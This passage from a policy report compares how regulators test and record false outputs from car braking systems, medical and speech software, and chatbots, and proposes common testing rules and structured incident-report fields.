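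The EU AI Act's accuracy duties don't apply directly to cars. Under separate EU law, a manufacturer must get each type of vehicle approved before selling it, and the AI Act mostly leaves vehicle software to that system. Articles 102 to 110 of the Act link the two by amending other EU laws. For vehicles, they require the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules. These articles have applied since 27 July 2026, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a US think tank.

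The type-approval rules for braking are much more specific than Article 15. They draw on UN Regulation 152, which also tests for both missed obstacles and false braking, though NHTSA considers it too lenient because it permits some low-speed contact. A European regulator can therefore fail a car for braking in a specified harmless situation, but there is no equivalent test for a chatbot that invents a court case.

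**Medical software.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes an approach between those of the braking standard and Article 15. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, its regulations require evidence that doctors read the images better with the software's help. Suitable measures include sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that doctors catch, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they clear. The regulations don't set a minimum for either.

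Specificity matters because most alarms about a rare disease can be false even when readers are usually right, as with alarms about guns at a school. Testing the doctor and the software together also shows whether doctors correct false marks or defer to them, which the Kenwood alert did not settle.

A tool that writes a report in sentences is harder to test this way. Examiners could still count missed and invented fractures, but the tool might also make up an earlier operation or misstate the patient's age, and no list of diseases would cover those errors.

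### A common test or a common limit

The best argument for common requirements is that all these systems should sometimes report nothing. Regulators could require developers to test such cases, as NHTSA does with its steel plate. Developers would test speech recognisers on recordings without speech, object detectors on scenes without any of their listed objects, and language models on questions that have no answer or that they can't answer from their sources.

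Regulators could test systems on the same kind of matched pairs as a shared research programme, so that developers couldn't pass with a system that rarely outputs anything. Developers would publish the rates of false outputs, missed outputs and abstentions. Before buying a speech recogniser, customers could then check how often it writes words when nobody is speaking.

ASC's objection to the braking tests also applies here, and it is stronger for text because a developer can train a model on published questions. Regulators would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

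The strongest argument against a single legal category is that false outputs have no shared unit of harm. A limit on deceleration, measured in g, works for cars because harder braking makes a rear-end crash more likely. Invented words have no similar measure. Two invented words in a medical transcript might be a "Thank you" at the end, which is a nuisance, or the name of an antibiotic, which could harm a patient.

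Open text also lacks a complete list of true answers. On the test track, the testers know the obstacle is a steel plate because they put it there. A chatbot's answer may contain a claim that no examiner can quickly check, or one that is missing from the source but true. The error rate also depends on whether claims or replies are counted. If every reply contains 20 claims and one of them is false, 5 percent of the claims are false and 100 percent of the replies contain an error. A legal limit of 10 percent would allow or ban this model depending on which rate the law used. US vehicle safety law requires standards in objective terms, and a general ban on "hallucination" would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

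Common rules for testing and reporting therefore seem worthwhile, but not a common limit. A transport regulator could keep its limit in g and a medical regulator could set one for missed cancers, while both required results from matched cases in the same format. For general chatbots, regulators could start by requiring only the results, since they don't yet have a good basis for choosing a limit.

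## How incident reports sort false outputs

Tests with matched cases can only measure failures that someone thought to test for. Incident reports can reveal others, provided that a failure triggers a report and the form collects the right information. Existing schemes mostly record harm, which is a poor guide to why a system produced a false output.

### Crash reports in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The current rules are in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system, such as the software in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed together, but a driver must supervise it.

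The order does not cover a car using only adaptive cruise control or automatic emergency braking, so even the Honda complaints that alleged a crash would not lead to reports unless a Level 2 system was also on.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, if someone alleges that its braking contributed to another vehicle's collision. The company must report the crash based on the allegation, before checking it. The reporting requirement applies only if the driving system was on at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end.

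Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs a tow. Companies report less serious crashes monthly, but only those involving automated driving systems, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit another vehicle.

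Suppose a car brakes for a shadow and the van behind runs into it, causing $5,000 of damage but no injuries, airbag deployments or tows. If a Level 2 system was driving, the company doesn't have to report the crash. If the car was a robotaxi, the company has to include the crash in a monthly report. With only $800 of damage, the robotaxi's crash wouldn't have to be reported either, because the van hit the robotaxi and not the other way round. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that these limits were meant to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car, but being hit from behind is also the most likely result of false braking.

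Companies do not have to report incidents that don't involve a crash. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, and said it also relies on owners' complaints and media coverage. As far as NHTSA could establish, none of the complaints in its Tesla investigation involved a crash, so none would have required a report.

Companies could submit a monthly total of false activations instead of filling in a form for each one. This would limit the extra work, which is a reasonable concern. NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year from the whole industry, while Tesla alone had 25,731 reports of unexpected braking in its files.

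### What the crash form leaves out

According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the reports may show common patterns in crashes that reflect a defect. The form is much better suited to finding patterns in the surroundings than in the software. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the fields used until June 2025, has nine fields for weather and 11 for where the other vehicle made contact. An analyst can look up whether the car hit an animal or a pole, but no standard field records what the software had detected. The current form has fewer fields.

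If a car braked for a shadow and another vehicle hit it, the car would appear in this data as stopped or going straight. The entry could be identical for a car that braked correctly for a child. Only the narrative, a free-text description of the crash, would show the difference, and only if the company knew why the car braked and included the reason.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a report's narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted records. NHTSA receives the full text and can demand more data, so the redactions mainly affect outside researchers.

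Narratives can still be useful. For IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) classified the narratives of driverless-car crashes by hand. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and estimated that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40 percent less often per mile than human-driven cars in the same areas. If Waymo's cars often braked dangerously when nothing was in the way, one would expect them to be rear-ended more often. But the researchers consider hand-coding unsustainable as the number of incidents grows.

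They also needed mileage figures from Waymo, which the order doesn't require companies to report. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that the counts aren't adjusted for distance travelled. A company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may also report more crashes than one that has to hear about them from owners.

### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

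- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" is important for generated text, because a false sentence in a medical record harms nobody until someone acts on it.

Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, or 10 after a death. They must then investigate, and they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This is an advantage over the US order, which requires a company to pass on new information it receives but not to look for it.

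The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first aim of reporting. The Commission also drafted a template with five main sections, intended to give authorities across the EU consistent and comparable data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

Article 73 had a start date of 2 August 2026, but the main duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so there may be few reports before December 2027.

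### Two voluntary schemes

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It is a template for governments and other organisations, which decide whether to adopt it and which events must be reported. The framework lists 29 items, seven of them mandatory, and has separate headings for harm, data and input, the model, and task and output. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, in which harm occurs, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The European Commission wants to align its own approach with the framework.

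The AI Incident Database is public and relies heavily on news reports. Anyone can submit an event, and editors decide whether to include it. The database covers near misses as well as actual harm. One of its classification systems, GMF, records the AI system's goal, the method it used and the technical failure. Annotators mark each failure as "known" or "potential", which is sensible because news stories rarely include the sensor data or the model's internal activity.

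These labels can still be too broad to identify a cause. "Generalization failure", for example, means that a model performed badly on inputs unlike its training data. An annotator might apply it both to words Whisper transcribes from a silent pause and to a self-driving car's reaction to an unusual shadow, though engineers would fix the two systems differently.

### Three events and four schemes

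Suppose three incidents occur. A car with a Level 2 system brakes hard on an empty road, and nobody hits it. A speech recogniser in a clinic adds an antibiotic to the transcript of an appointment while the patient is silent. A lawyer files a brief that cites a case a chatbot invented.

| Scheme | Braking without a crash | Antibiotic in a transcript | Invented court case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | No report | Not covered | Not covered |
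| Article 73 | Not covered | Usually no report | No report for an ordinary chatbot |
| OECD framework | Voluntary, as a hazard | Voluntary, as a hazard or an incident | Voluntary, as a hazard or an incident |
| AI Incident Database | If someone submits it and editors accept it | If someone submits it and editors accept it | If someone submits it and editors accept it |

If a car brakes on a road that seems empty to the driver, the driver can complain to NHTSA, which would probably file the event under unexpected braking. From the complaint, an analyst could learn the car's model, its speed and the driver's impression that the road was empty. To learn whether the software had misread a reflection or a shadow, NHTSA would have to open an investigation and ask for the car's data, as it did with Tesla.

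A transcription tool that only writes up appointments is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even if the patient were seriously harmed. If the tool counts as a medical device, it may be high-risk. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 applies to such devices only for breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health is reported under the existing medical device rules.

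The invented antibiotic might therefore reach a medical regulator as a device fault, with no label connecting it to other speech recognisers. How much an analyst could learn depends mostly on whether the clinic kept the recording, which would show that the patient was silent. Without it, the antibiotic could be an invention, a misheard word or something the patient said.

The lawyer's court brief is unlikely to be reported to any of the official schemes. Even a false citation from a judge's high-risk research tool would be reportable only if it contributed to serious harm, such as a breach of someone's right to a fair trial.

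Invented citations are the best documented of the three, because judges write about them in public decisions. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects these decisions in a database, which had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. It separates invented cases from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misrepresents. These categories help in finding causes, because a chatbot may invent a case because it lacks a fact, but it can misrepresent a real judgment even when the text is in its input.

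Charlotin counts court cases, not false citations, and one brief can contain many. The total also leaves out false citations that nobody checked. A rise could mean that chatbots invent more citations, that more lawyers use chatbots, or that judges have become more suspicious. As with NHTSA's crash counts, we can't calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI.

The AI Incident Database has entries related to all three kinds of event, but one entry covers a surge of complaints about Tesla's braking while another covers a single lawyer's court filing. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to which failure is more common.

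### One broad label or one for each sector

A single "hallucination" label would put all three events in one category. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports with that label in one year: 60 of invented citations, 30 of invented transcripts and 10 of false braking. The next year it again receives 100, but 30 are of invented citations and 60 are of invented transcripts. A regulator that tracks only the total would miss that reports of invented transcripts had doubled, and might conclude that a new chatbot safeguard had no effect even though reports of invented citations had halved.

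The remedies also differ, since checking whether a case exists wouldn't help a car that misreads a reflection.

Sector labels avoid this confusion but hide patterns that span sectors. Suppose the same speech recogniser invents sentences in a clinic, a police station and a courtroom, and each institution reports to a different authority, which sees only one odd transcript. Someone with all three reports might notice that the false sentence always came during a long pause, and that one software update could fix the problem everywhere.

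A search of incident reports from all sectors for outputs produced from empty inputs would find these three transcripts and the car that braked on an empty road. The car would need a different repair, but the search would still show that developers in several fields need to test their systems on empty inputs.

The broad label seems the worse of the two mistakes for anyone trying to fix a system, because it leaves out information that the person filing the report usually has. Reports with sector labels at least go to people who understand the equipment.

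### Separate fields for input, output, confidence and harm

A form doesn't have to choose between the two. It could record the sector and have separate fields for the condition of the input, the type of output, the confidence the system stated and the harm that followed. The three events might look like this:

| Field | Car | Transcript | Court brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input condition | Road empty; sensor signal unknown | Patient silent | Question answerable only from outside knowledge |
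| Output type | False detection | Invented transcript | Confabulation |
| Stated confidence | Detector's score, if the car saved it | No-speech probability, if the software saved it | None given |
| Harm | None | None if the doctor notices | Wasted court time, possible penalty |

An analyst could then count only the invented transcripts, or find every event with empty input, without assuming that those events share a cause.

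The form's input field should record what was there separately from what the sensor or microphone picked up, because a lidar can receive a real echo on an empty road. If the form records only what the driver saw, an analyst could wrongly group that echo with Whisper's response to silence.

Confidence is harder to record. A chatbot may give no probability, and a confident tone can't replace one. A car or speech recogniser may not keep its confidence score unless the developer has arranged to save it. Even a saved score may not reach the people who need it, as happened at Kenwood High School. "Not stated" and "not saved" should be separate answers, because the developer can fix "not saved" by keeping better records.

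A fifth field, for the model and its version, would probably reveal more patterns across sectors than the confidence field. It would connect the clinic's transcript with the courtroom's if both used the same recogniser. NHTSA already asks for the version of the driving system, but companies can claim it is confidential. A regulator could replace the public version number with a code that stays the same across reports, as NHTSA does for individual vehicles.

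None of the four schemes appears to have all of these fields. The OECD framework comes closest, with headings for input, output, model and harm, but these are too broad to ensure that a report records, for example, that a microphone picked up only silence. The AI Incident Database's "known" and "potential" labels indicate how sure the annotators are about the failure, not how sure the system was. NHTSA's order covers harm and the crash scene in detail but has no standard field for what the software perceived.

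Adding fields would also leave more of them blank. A company often can't establish within five days what a sensor picked up, and a hospital that bought a transcription tool may never have access to the tool's internal scores. People filing reports should be able to answer "unknown" at first and correct it later. NHTSA already requires companies to update certain fields, including the narrative, when they receive new information, so it wouldn't need a new procedure.

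NHTSA plans to turn its order into a regulation, which would be a good time to add a field for the object the software was reacting to. A company that has already examined the car's data could report this with little effort, and researchers could then separate false braking from correct braking without reading thousands of narratives.
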